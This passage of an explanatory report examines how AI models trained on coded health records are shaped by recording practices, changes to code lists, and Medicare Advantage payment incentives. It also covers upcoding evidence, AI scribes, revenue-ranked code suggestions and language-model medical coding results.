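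−log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

To make a forecast, the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. If 6 of 60 simulated futures contain a stroke, the predicted risk is 10%.

Waxler and colleagues trained Comet on 115 billion events from January 2012 to April 2025. The largest version, with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), matched or outperformed single-purpose models on most of 78 tasks. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best single-purpose model. Accuracy rose steadily with model size and the amount of training, but the researchers tested only one way of making tokens and one vocabulary size, so their results show the value of scale only for that representation.

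Epic now calls the models Curiosity. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) mentions possible uses in chronic disease, diagnosis and hospital operations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that the underlying database has grown to more than 320 million patients.

Delphi-2M is far smaller and uses a coarser vocabulary. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). It has about 2.2 million parameters and 1,258 possible states, most of them ICD-10 codes cut to three characters. Only the first occurrence of each diagnosis is recorded, so a second case of pneumonia is left out. The diagnoses come from the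 ICD-10 chapters on diseases, not those for symptoms, injuries and social circumstances.

Delphi-2M predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. It gives each possible diagnosis *j* a rate λ*ⱼ*, and the rates add up to Λ. Then

P(next event is *j*) = λ*ⱼ* / Λ

average wait for the next event = 1 / Λ

If a person's rates add up to 0.5 events a year and the rate for pneumonia is 0.02, the average wait for the next event is two years, and the chance that it will be pneumonia is 4%.

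Delphi-2M's average AUROC across diseases was about 0.76 among people of the same sex and similar age, and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. For diabetes, a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted better than the whole history of diagnoses. Artificial "no event" tokens were added to the histories about every five years to break up long gaps. In a test of ways to represent time, a standard language-model design with these tokens ranked patients almost as well as Delphi-2M but could not estimate rates.

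Both models predict the next *recorded* event, so uneven recording distorts their forecasts just as it distorts those of a model trained on a single code. If a database has no false codes but records 80% of septicemia (severe blood infection) cases for some people and 10% for others, a perfectly trained model will predict an eightfold difference between two people at equal risk.

Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M's predictions depended partly on which sources a person's records came from. UK Biobank combines hospital records, primary care records, registries and volunteers' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. Hospitals supplied 93% of the septicemia diagnoses, and the model predicted septicemia at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital data as for people who had none. For diseases found only in hospital records, the average difference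 was tenfold. Part of the gap is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but the researchers conclude that some of these associations are artifacts of how the data were assembled.

In one evaluation, Comet flagged many patients for liver, pancreatic or joint diseases weeks before the first diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues point out that the evaluation cannot show whether the model detected the disease before doctors did or responded to tests they had already ordered. At some stage, Comet also flagged osteoarthritis in most patients who turned out to have other joint diseases. The researchers attribute this partly to how common osteoarthritis is and partly to early diagnoses that were imprecise or wrong.

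Few studies have checked whether such patterns hold elsewhere. Hama reviewed 84 studies that applied deep learning to sequences of diagnosis codes, most often to predict the diagnosis at the next visit. Only 7 tested whether the model still worked in other patient groups, periods or places.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

Three studies from 2026 changed the representation and kept the rest of the model largely the same. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a model on the records of two million patients at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Some versions used separate tokens for a test and its result, as Comet does. Others used a joint token, such as "glucose, third range". The versions with joint tokens did better on 73 of 74 prediction tasks, though the average gain in AUROC was only 0.008.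 They also needed 39.5% less computation.

When the researchers removed the results and kept only the codes, the two methods performed equally well, which suggests that the advantage of joint tokens comes from how they handle results. With separate tokens, "top range" means high blood sugar after one token and failing kidneys after another, and the model has to learn every such pairing from the data. A joint token makes the pairing in advance. Comet has vastly more data to learn the pairings from, so the gain might be smaller there.

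Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in adults. They trained 156 models on MIMIC-IV hospital stays and used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict the next 24. Joint tokens raised the average AUROC for all four groups of yes-or-no outcomes by 0.002 to 0.033, although one outcome, high potassium, became harder to predict. The benefit was larger for predicting actual values. For lowest heart rate, the rank correlation between predicted and observed values rose from 0.445 to 0.694. Splitting results into 100 ranges instead of 10 did not help consistently, even though it would separate more cases like the potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0.

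The same study also converted the records to a format that intensive care specialists had designed, which cut the vocabulary from 17,752 tokens to 397. Predictions improved for four of eight groups of outcomes and worsened for two. Predictions of blood pressure and heart rate improved most, while those of low blood sugar and the start of dialysis got worse. The inputs Lee and colleagues list for this format include laboratory results, vital signs and drugs, but no diagnosis codes. For predicting the next day in intensive care, well-chosen measurements can apparently make up for much of the lost detail.

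Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between raw codes and groups in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*. They kept each full code and added the broader families it belongs to, so S72.001A also counts as S72, S7 and S. The model can then apply what it has learned about other fractures to a rare fracture code. They trained one model to predict hidden codes in a patient's history and another on a network of diagnoses that occur together.

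Adding families improved AUROC by a small but statistically significant amount in 26 of 28 comparisons on MIMIC-IV. For readmission, the best result rose from 0.681 to 0.692 in the first model and from 0.699 to 0.711 in the second. When the researchers applied both models to intensive care patients from other American hospitals, only the broadest family, the code's first letter, still improved AUROC in the first model, possibly because hospitals differ less in the broad type of disease they record than in the exact code they choose.

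| Source | Training data | Vocabulary | What the model learns to predict | Measured effect of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waxler and colleagues | 118 million patients | 7,105 tokens | Next token | Not tested |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 402,799 volunteers | 1,258 states | Next diagnosis or death, and when | "No event" tokens brought a standard design close to Delphi-2M |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.0 million patients | 10,889 to 35,432 tokens | Next token | Joint tokens: AUROC +0.008 |
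| Lee and colleagues | MIMIC-IV stays | 17,752 tokens, or 397 after conversion | Next token | Joint tokens: AUROC +0.002 to +0.033 |
| Thukral and colleagues | MIMIC-IV diagnoses | ICD codes plus broader families | Hidden codes, or links between codes | Code families: AUROC up to +0.026 |

A fixed vocabulary causes a more basic problem when a model moves to another hospital, because the model may have no token for events recorded there. Guo and colleagues applied their Toronto models to MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, and found that 69.8% of its events had no matching token in the Toronto vocabulary. For events that consist of a code alone, it was over 85%. The best transferred model still had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for the best model trained from scratch on the Boston data.

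### Long COVID before and after its code

A code list can lack a code for a disease, as happened with long COVID. Patients were describing lasting fatigue, breathlessness and trouble concentrating by the spring of 2020, but the American code, U09.9 ("post COVID-19 condition, unspecified"), did not take effect until October 1, 2021. Until then, coders could use a general code for the aftereffects of an infection or code only the symptoms.

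A model trained on records from that period could learn that codes for fatigue or breathlessness often followed a COVID-19 diagnosis, but it could not learn to predict long COVID, because no token represented the condition and no label marked who had it. Delphi-2M's training data end in June 2020, and its vocabulary has no codes from the U chapter, so the model can represent long COVID only through other diagnoses.

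To find long COVID patients, researchers needed a substitute label. Emily Pfaff and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Who Has Long COVID in the USA*, used visits to specialist long COVID clinics. They trained models on 597 clinic patients from a large pool of American records, and the models distinguished these patients from others who had had COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.92. But a patient had to find a clinic and get an appointment to count as a case, so the models may have partly learned who gets specialist care.

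The new code did not remove that problem. *Coding Long COVID* (Pfaff et al., 2023) examined 33,782 patients who had received U09.9. They were disproportionately female, White and non-Hispanic, and tended to live in areas with low poverty and unemployment. Surveys suggest that only part of this pattern reflects the illness. In June 2022 the National Center for Health Statistics reported that 9.4% of American women and 5.5% of men said they currently had long COVID, which fits the excess of women among the coded patients. But nearly 9% of Hispanic adults reported having it, compared with 7.5% of non-Hispanic White adults. A model trained on the early codes would probably underestimate Hispanic patients' risk.

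The start date of the long COVID code also creates a false trend. Recorded cases go from none in September 2021 to many in the following months, although the number of ill people did not jump. A developer who trains a model on data from before and after that date has to treat the code's earlier absence as missing information, or the model will learn that nobody had long COVID in 2020.

### When the whole list changes

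In October 2015 the United States replaced its version of ICD-9 with ICD-10-CM, and every diagnosis code changed at once. The number of codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. Type 2 diabetes, for instance, moved from codes that begin with 250 to codes that begin with E11. Unless the old codes were mapped to the new ones, a model trained on these records would treat a patient's long-standing diabetes as ending that autumn and a new disease as beginning.

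Official tables link ICD-9-CM codes to ICD-10-CM codes, but they can't add distinctions that the old codes didn't make. ICD-9-CM divided asthma mainly by cause, into allergic and nonallergic types, whereas ICD-10-CM divides it mainly by severity. An old asthma code therefore doesn't show which new one the patient would have received. Definitions also changed. A heart attack counted as acute for eight weeks in ICD-9-CM but counts as acute for four in ICD-10-CM, so a patient who returns to hospital in the sixth week now gets a different kind of code.

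Many clinical datasets span a change from one ICD version to another. Thukral and colleagues converted MIMIC-IV's older codes to ICD-10. Comet uses ICD-10-CM codes, but its data start in 2012, so its earliest American diagnoses must have been translated somehow. Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million Danes, whose diagnoses from before 1995 were in ICD-8. The average AUROC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a comparable British test. Converting the older codes may have contributed to the gap, but the Danish data also lacked information on smoking, alcohol and weight.

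American hospitals still bill in ICD-10-CM. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in effect since 2022, would change the structure of the codes as well as their number. Coders can join a stem code for a disease to extension codes that add details, such as how severe it is, which side of the body it affects or whether the diagnosis is provisional. The codes could then distinguish a provisional diagnosis of severe pneumonia from a confirmed diagnosis of mild pneumonia.

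Combinable codes would bring back the choice between separate and joint tokens that Guo and colleagues studied. A separate token for "severe" would keep the vocabulary small, but the model would have to learn what the word means for each disease. A joint token for every combination would avoid that, but many combinations would be too rare to estimate. The extensions also help only if hospitals record them. If one hospital adds severity to every pneumonia code and another uses the stem code alone, a model trained on both cannot distinguish mild from severe cases at the second.

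## How payment changes which diagnoses are recorded

Code lists change only occasionally, but insurers and hospitals always have a reason to prefer some codes to others. The effect on recorded diagnoses is easiest to measure in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of eligible Medicare patients. Researchers can compare their members with people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service and doctors gain little by recording every illness. Much of the evidence comes from MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the latest annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The review projects that Medicare will pay the plans $615 billion in 2026.

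### How a diagnosis raises the payment

A member's risk score is a prediction of spending. CMS builds it with a regression on people in traditional Medicare, using one year's diagnoses, grouped into HCCs, together with age, sex and a few other characteristics to predict the next year's spending. This gives a dollar amount for each characteristic and each HCC. CMS divides the amounts by average spending to turn them into weights, so a person with average predicted costs has a score of 1.0. Then

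risk score = (demographic weight + HCC weights) ÷ normalization factor × (1 − 0.059)

monthly payment = base rate × risk score

The normalization factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1.0 as recorded illness there rises. It is 1.079 for 2027, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). The last term, the coding adjustment, lowers plans' scores because plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. The law requires CMS to make this cut at least 5.9%.

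Suppose the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia belongs to one of these plans, lives at home, and has diabetes with chronic complications. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation to MedPAC, gives weights of 0.395 for a woman of her age without Medicaid (the program for people with low incomes), 0.166 for the diabetes, and 0.455 for vascular disease with complications. The table shows how the plan's payment changes if someone also records vascular disease, using a hypothetical base rate of $1,000.

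| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and vascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.561 | 1.016 |
| Risk score | 0.489 | 0.886 |
| Monthly payment | $489 | $886 |

The second diagnosis brings the plan about $4,760 a year, whether or not she receives any treatment for it.

The base rate depends on the plan's bid, which is its price for covering standard Medicare benefits. If the bid is below a local benchmark, the plan receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mostly on extra benefits such as dental care. The risk score multiplies the benchmark, so more codes mean a larger rebate. In an example from MedPAC, two plans cover identical members at a cost of $900 a month each. The plan with an average score of 0.97 gets a rebate of $15 per member, while the plan that raised its score to 1.03 by coding more gets $52. A third plan with a score of 0.97 and a top quality rating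 gets $49. A plan that records fewer codes therefore has less to offer new members, even if its care is better.

### Why correct codes can lead to overpayment

The formula's inputs are its weakness because the plans that receive the money also supply the diagnoses. The weights come from traditional Medicare, where most diagnoses appear on claims that Medicare tends to pay by procedure. Doctors therefore often leave out illnesses they did not need to mention.

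In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have a severe form of a disease that adds $6,000 a year to each person's costs, and another 100 have a mild form that adds $1,000. Doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases. The regression compares the 100 people with the code to the 900 without it, whose costs include an average of $111 each from the unrecorded mild cases. It therefore values the code at $5,889 and adds $111 to everyone's baseline. Total payments for the disease equal its cost of $700,000.

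A private plan with the same 1,000 members records all 200 cases. It receives $5,889 for each case plus $111 for every member, or about $1.29 million in total, although the 200 patients still cost only $700,000 more than healthy ones. Every diagnosis is correct, so the plan has not upcoded. The payment is too high because it is calculated as if doctors had left out the mild cases.

If CMS recalculated the weights from the plan's own data, the code would be worth $3,500 and the total would be right again. But a plan that still recorded only severe cases would then receive half of what its patients cost, so it would have to start recording mild ones too. Plans would also still receive $3,500 for each person they recorded as having the disease who didn't have it. The formula predicts spending well only if nobody changes their coding in response to it, and any changes also end up in the records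 that developers use to train clinical models.

### How plans find more diagnoses

Plans have two main tools for adding diagnoses. In a health-risk assessment, a clinician reviews a member's conditions at an annual checkup or during a home visit arranged by the plan. In a chart review, staff search existing medical records for diagnoses that never reached the insurer. MedPAC counted the HCCs that came from each tool in 2022 and estimated the payments plans received in 2023 for HCCs with no other source.

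| | Health-risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one HCC from this source | 7.7 million | 12.0 million |
| HCCs identified | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
| HCCs with no other source that year | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Payments for HCCs with no other source | $15 billion | $24 billion |

MedPAC estimates the combined figure at about $34 billion, which is about half of its estimate for all extra coding in 2023. The combined figure is less than the sum of the two, presumably because they overlap.

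Both tools have legitimate uses. An assessment can reveal that a patient needs care, and a chart review can find diagnoses that a doctor's claim omitted or had too few fields to hold. But assessments sometimes rely on patients' own accounts of their health, and can record conditions that have resolved or that no test supports. If a plan records a serious disease and no doctor or hospital treats it for the rest of the year, either the diagnosis is doubtful or the patient is missing out on care. Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched charts for codes to add but did not check the codes they had already submitted.

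Insurers also look for gaps in their own data, such as a member who takes insulin but has no diabetes code. Some pay doctors for each form they complete or each diagnosis they confirm. By 2020, some plans and vendors appeared to be using AI to choose the charts most likely to raise revenue. Generative tools such as ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, became common later.

Who owns a doctor's practice also affects which diagnoses are recorded. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025) on primary care doctors who joined corporate practices, which often take a share of what Medicare pays the plan. Their patients' risk scores rose 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If the patients had become a third sicker, at least one of those measures should have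 risen.

### How much Medicare pays for extra coding

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. Coding adds $22 billion. Favorable selection adds $57 billion, because people who join private plans tend to need less spending than their risk scores predict. Without these two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

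To estimate the coding effect, MedPAC compares the risk scores of plan members with those of people in traditional Medicare who have the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (whether they live in a nursing home, for example). It assumes that these groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. For 2026 it projects that plan members' scores will be 10% higher. The 5.9% cut removes more than half of that:

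1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.04

Removing the whole difference would take a cut of 9.3%, by MedPAC's calculation.

The estimate assumes that plan members are as healthy as similar people in traditional Medicare. It is too high if they are sicker and too low if they are healthier. MedPAC added more characteristics to the comparison and found little change. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whom MedPAC cites, checked medical records and laboratory results, which coders do not control. They found that diabetes was more common among plan members, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that obesity appeared 96% more often in plans' payment data than in traditional Medicare's, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often.

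Coding also differs greatly among insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, coding ranged from about 8% below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. About half of all insurers, with 16% of members, coded so lightly that the uniform cut took away more than their extra coding brought in, while the rest kept a net gain. A larger uniform cut would save Medicare money, but it would penalize the light coders further and still leave the heaviest coders with a net gain.

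Insurers dispute these estimates. In *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), AHIP, the insurers' trade association, points out that CMS studies the coding gap every year and has kept the adjustment at the legal minimum. CMS kept the minimum again for 2027, saying that applying it uniformly was "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". Insurers and other groups also told CMS that the gap had narrowed and that deeper cuts would underfund the plans.

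CMS's position is somewhat credible because the agency has the data and the authority to make a larger cut. But CMS did not give its own estimate in its reply to these comments, so outsiders cannot tell where its analysis differs from MedPAC's. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a fact sheet, also projects that coding and population trends will raise plans' risk scores by another 2.5% in 2027.

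The critics have a better case against the precision of MedPAC's projections. AHIP was responding to an estimate that coding would raise scores by 16% in 2025. A year later, with newer data, MedPAC lowered that estimate to 12%. Most of the drop came from slower growth in coding and a new payment formula that reduced scores more than expected. A change in method accounted for only 0.3 points.

Insurers can also fairly argue that some of their extra codes describe real illnesses that traditional Medicare does not record, and MedPAC agrees. But these codes do not justify the extra payment, because the weights already include the cost of the unrecorded diagnoses, as the example of the 1,000 people shows.

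The dispute has continued this fall. In September, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its overpayment analysis before an industry audience (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

### What the V28 formula changed

The new formula, V28, replaced V24 in three annual steps from 2024 to 2026. CMS removed some diagnoses that plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did, and limited the weights of others. Angina, a type of chest pain, no longer counts. It had appeared 2.5 times as often in the heaviest-coding plans as in traditional Medicare. Diabetes now has the same weight with or without complications, because plans had recorded the complicated forms far more often and the simple form less often.

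MedPAC calculates that using V24 alone in 2024 would have put plan members' scores about 18% above comparable scores in traditional Medicare, while using V28 alone would have put them about 9% above. The reduction was generally larger for insurers that had coded more heavily.

| Coding under V24, relative to traditional Medicare | Share of members | Change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
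| More than 10% below | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

Insurers with similar coding levels under V24 sometimes had different levels under V28. Three that coded between 14.5% and 14.9% above traditional Medicare under V24 were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% above it under V28, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses.

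The change also reduces accuracy. A plan now receives the same amount for a patient with simple diabetes as for one with complications, unless the complications have codes in other HCCs. CMS gave up some clinical detail because plans' coding of it had become unreliable.

The gap between what Medicare pays for plan members and what they would cost in traditional Medicare fell from 21% in 2023 to a projected 14% in 2026. Insurers have partly adapted by lowering their bids, so rebates still reached a record. They may also learn to code for the new formula, V28. When CMS removed diagnoses from an earlier version in 2014, coding grew faster during the changeover. MedPAC has only one year of actual V28 scores, and its projection does not explicitly account for insurers changing how they code.

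### The 2027 rule on chart reviews

From 2027, CMS will ignore most diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, those the plan does not tie to a particular visit or service. Medicare has long required each diagnosis to come from a face-to-face encounter, and an unlinked record does not identify one. Plans submitted 88.8 million such records for 2023. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, billing provider and date (within three days) and found no match for about 85%.

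A diagnosis with no match may still be correct. CMS believes most of these records should have been submitted as reports of a visit, or could be linked to one. Either way, the government was paying for diagnoses without knowing which service had produced them.

The rule has an exception for people who switch insurers, because the new insurer may be unable to link a diagnosis to a visit that the old one covered. CMS estimates that the rule will reduce payments by 1.53% on average, compared with 1.78% without the exception. At the fact sheet's payment levels, 1.53% is roughly $8 billion. That is much less than the $24 billion that MedPAC attributed to chart reviews in 2023, though the figures cover different years and use different formulas.

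Linked chart reviews and health-risk assessments still count toward payment. One commenter warned CMS that plans could recover some of the money by linking their reviews to visits. CMS replied that the rule was meant to improve data integrity, not to reduce coding by a particular amount. The rule may do both, since a plan that links a diagnosis to a real visit has at least shown that the patient saw someone.

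In a February letter, the industry group AHIP (2026) supported limits on unlinked reviews but argued that the proposed changes for 2027, taken together, would underfund the plans. CMS then dropped a proposal to recalculate the formula with newer data, so the 2027 weights will still reflect diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS expects payments to rise by 2.48% overall, before counting growth in risk scores.

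### Alternatives to the current formula

MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS use two years of diagnoses, exclude those found only in health-risk assessments, and then adjust for any remaining gap. Using two years would capture chronic illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare record only occasionally. In September 2026 the commission began looking at a wider set of options.

In a preliminary analysis, Johnson first examined how well the current scores account for differences among plans. He divided each plan's 2024 bid by its average risk score, after adjusting for local costs. If risk scores captured every difference between members, and plans were equally efficient and profitable, the result would be the same for every plan. The adjusted bid at the 90th percentile was 40% higher than the one at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects real differences in efficiency, overhead and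 profit, and the analysis cannot show how much is due to errors in the scores.

CMS could calculate the weights from private plans' own records of care. The weights would then reflect how those plans code and treat patients, but plans would still gain by adding diagnoses. CMS could also drop the diagnoses that leave the most room for judgment, or cut payments more for insurers that code more heavily. Patient surveys could supply health information that does not come from insurers. Data on the care patients receive could also help, although paying more for patients who use more services would weaken the incentive to avoid unnecessary ones.

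Johnson also lists machine learning, which might predict spending better than the present linear formula but would be harder to interpret. It would not solve the main problem by itself, because payment under a model trained on the same diagnoses would still depend on the codes recorded, and plans could use software to find the combinations that pay most.

MedPAC may publish a chapter on these options in June 2027, but agreement will be difficult. The research organization RAND surveyed 52 experts, including researchers, patient advocates, policymakers and people from the industry, and found no proposal that all the groups would fully support (Minemyer, 2026, *Little room for stakeholder consensus among potential Medicare Advantage reforms*).

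### Telling gaming from sicker patients

An audit can show that a patient's chart doesn't support a code. In September 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published audits of a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan. Both had often exaggerated how sick their members were and received almost $180 million too much over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

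Audits check whether patients' charts support the recorded diagnoses, while MedPAC's estimate compares coding with that in traditional Medicare. A correct diagnosis that traditional Medicare would have missed therefore adds to coding intensity but passes an audit, and an unsupported diagnosis fails an audit even if doctors in traditional Medicare make the same mistake equally often. Audits are slow and have recovered little. MedPAC reports that CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007 and recovered just $13.7 million, because it could reclaim money only for the 7,437 patients whose charts it had sampled. A 2023 rule would have let CMS apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025, and CMS has filed a notice of appeal.

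Auditors therefore need to choose their targets well, and a high rate of diagnoses is a poor guide because some insurers really do have sicker members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to rank insurers by their willingness to exaggerate. Let *t* be the true share of an insurer's members with a disease and *r* the share it reports. The insurer chooses *r* to maximize

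R(*r*) − λ × c(*r* − *t*)

Here R is the payment and c is the burden of reporting too many cases, such as the work of producing evidence and the risk of a penalty. The number λ measures how strongly that burden deters a given insurer, so an insurer with a low λ exaggerates more.

In the paper's example, R(*r*) is *r* and c is the square of the exaggeration, so the best choice is *r* = *t* + 1/(2λ). Insurer 1 has healthy members (*t* = 5%) and a λ of 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer 2 has sicker members (*t* = 12%) and a λ of 30, so it reports about 14%. An auditor who looked only at reported rates would investigate insurer 2, although insurer 1 reports double its true rate.

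Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown. An analyst can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would report for the same patients. For insurer 1's members, insurer 2 would report 5% plus 1/60, or 6.7%, instead of 10%. Insurer 2 never covers those people, but the analyst can estimate the figure from its reports on its own similar members.

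Ranking insurers this way works only if patients who look alike in the data are equally likely to have the disease whichever insurer they choose. MedPAC's method needs a similar assumption. Comparing patients on more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible, but those characteristics must be accurate, and an insurer may have inflated a patient's earlier diagnoses too. The model also treats every reported case above the true rate as gaming. If the patient data are incomplete, an insurer that records diagnoses thoroughly may rank as badly as one that invents them. Auditors can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it cannot establish fraud.

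In simulated data, where the researchers knew who the worst offenders were, the method found them with fewer audits than selection by payment, random selection or outlier-detection software. In real Medicare claims, its rankings correlated with how common for-profit providers were. This result is promising because researchers already suspected that for-profit care encourages gaming, but it does not confirm that the highest-ranked cases involved gaming.

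### Birth weights in German hospitals

German newborns provide a cleaner test because payment depends partly on birth weight, which staff read off a scale. Germany's DRG payments for newborns have worked this way since 2003, with jumps at eight weight thresholds. A hospital can earn substantially more for a premature baby recorded just below a threshold than for one recorded just above it.

True birth weights should vary smoothly across the thresholds that affect payment. In *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, Jürges and Köberlein (2015) used German birth statistics from 1996 to 2010 to compare recorded weights before and after the payment system began. After it began, more babies than expected had recorded weights just below the thresholds. The researchers estimated that hospitals had shifted at least 12,000 premature babies into a lower weight class and gained more than €100 million.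 The shift was larger where the payment jumped more, which is hard to explain by changes in the babies.

Staff were more likely to lower the recorded weight of infants who could be expected to need expensive treatment, so the false weights still carried some information about health. But a model trained on these records would learn from birth weights that hospitals had altered in response to payment rules, so replacing diagnosis codes with physical measurements does not always protect a model from payment incentives.

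## AI tools that write notes and suggest codes

Staff in German hospitals altered birth weights by hand, but payment can also shape the record through the design of software, which now drafts many clinical notes and proposes many codes in the United States. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (GAO, 2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Hospital systems seem to be further ahead. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a late 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations, in which 60% were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns codes on its own.

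### From conversation to claim

Suppose the hospital that treated the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia uses all of these tools. An ambient scribe records her conversation with the physician and drafts a note, which the physician corrects and signs. After she goes home, a coding model reads the chart and proposes J18.9 for the pneumonia. Another program searches her laboratory results, orders and notes for uncoded conditions. It finds the sodium of 128 and the limit on fluids but no matching diagnosis, so it drafts a query to the physician. If the physician answers "hyponatremia", a coder can accept the program's suggested code, E87.1, and the stay moves from DRG 195 to DRG 194.

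GAO reports that software suggesting codes for a human coder to review is already widely used. Newer systems may assign codes without a coder.

Each tool works on what the previous one produced. Coders rely on the provider's statements, and a physician who signs a drafted note adopts everything in it. If the scribe writes "hyponatremia" where the physician said only that the sodium was a little low, and the physician doesn't notice, the coding model will find a documented diagnosis and the hospital won't need to send the physician a query.

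### Where revenue enters

An AI scribe can raise payments even if its developer didn't intend it to. Since 2021, the billing level of an office visit has depended on the complexity of the physician's decisions or on the total time spent. A note that lists every problem discussed and every result reviewed supports a higher level than a brief note about the same visit. A developer can also design a scribe to raise payments, for example by having it prompt the physician for details that would justify a higher level. Some scribes also suggest billing codes, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the data company Trilliant Health.

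A program that searches charts has to choose which of its many findings to show to busy staff. If it ranks them by money, each suggestion is worth

expected revenue = P(staff accept the code) × (payment with the code − payment without it)

For a patient with heart failure, low sodium and no recorded complication, the sodium code would add about $2,060 to the payment at fiscal 2026 Medicare rates. If the suggestion has a 60% chance of acceptance, its expected value is about $1,240. For a similar patient who already has another code of the same severity class, the sodium code adds nothing, so there is no financial reason to suggest it. A program that ranked findings by how likely the condition was would treat both patients the same.

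A program that looks only for missing codes can also lead a hospital to report too many, even if every code it suggests is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stays lack a code they should have, and another 50 have a code that the chart doesn't support. The total number of codes is then correct. If the program finds 40 of the missing codes and staff rightly accept them all, the hospital reports 40 codes too many, worth about $82,000 if each adds $2,060. Human review doesn't fix this, because reviewers who see only proposed additions have no reason to question the existing codes.

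Vendors advertise the extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues collected some of these marketing claims, including $11.3 million a year for one health system, McLaren Health Care, and a fivefold return on the price of the software. Any of the designs above could produce extra revenue, so these figures don't show how a program ranks its suggestions.

### How well language models assign codes

Payment can enter a coding model's training more subtly, through the codes it learns from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained two small open language models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. The models had to read each summary and list every diagnosis and procedure code that the hospital's coders had assigned. The main measure was F1:

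F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's codes that the coders also assigned, and recall is the share of the coders' codes that the model found.

The researchers first tried prompting alone, giving a model instructions and sometimes examples but no further training. They then trained the models on summaries paired with the correct lists of codes. In a reinforcement learning stage, a model wrote several lists for each summary, a program scored each list by its F1, and training reinforced the lists that scored above average. In the last variant, the researchers gave the model hints during training about codes it kept missing. The table shows F1 for the larger model on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 codes.

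| Method | 50 most common codes | All codes in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from prompting alone | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Training on paired examples | 73.0% | 52.0% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| PLM-ICD, an older design that scores every code | 73.5% | 59.6% |

Before training, the model was nearly useless at coding; afterward, it was about as good as the best older system. On the full list, the model trained with hints found 55% of the codes the coders had assigned, and 63% of the codes it proposed matched theirs. It did much worse on rare codes. Its F1 score, calculated separately for each code and then averaged, was only 21.2%. The test also left out codes with fewer than ten training examples, which would have been even harder.

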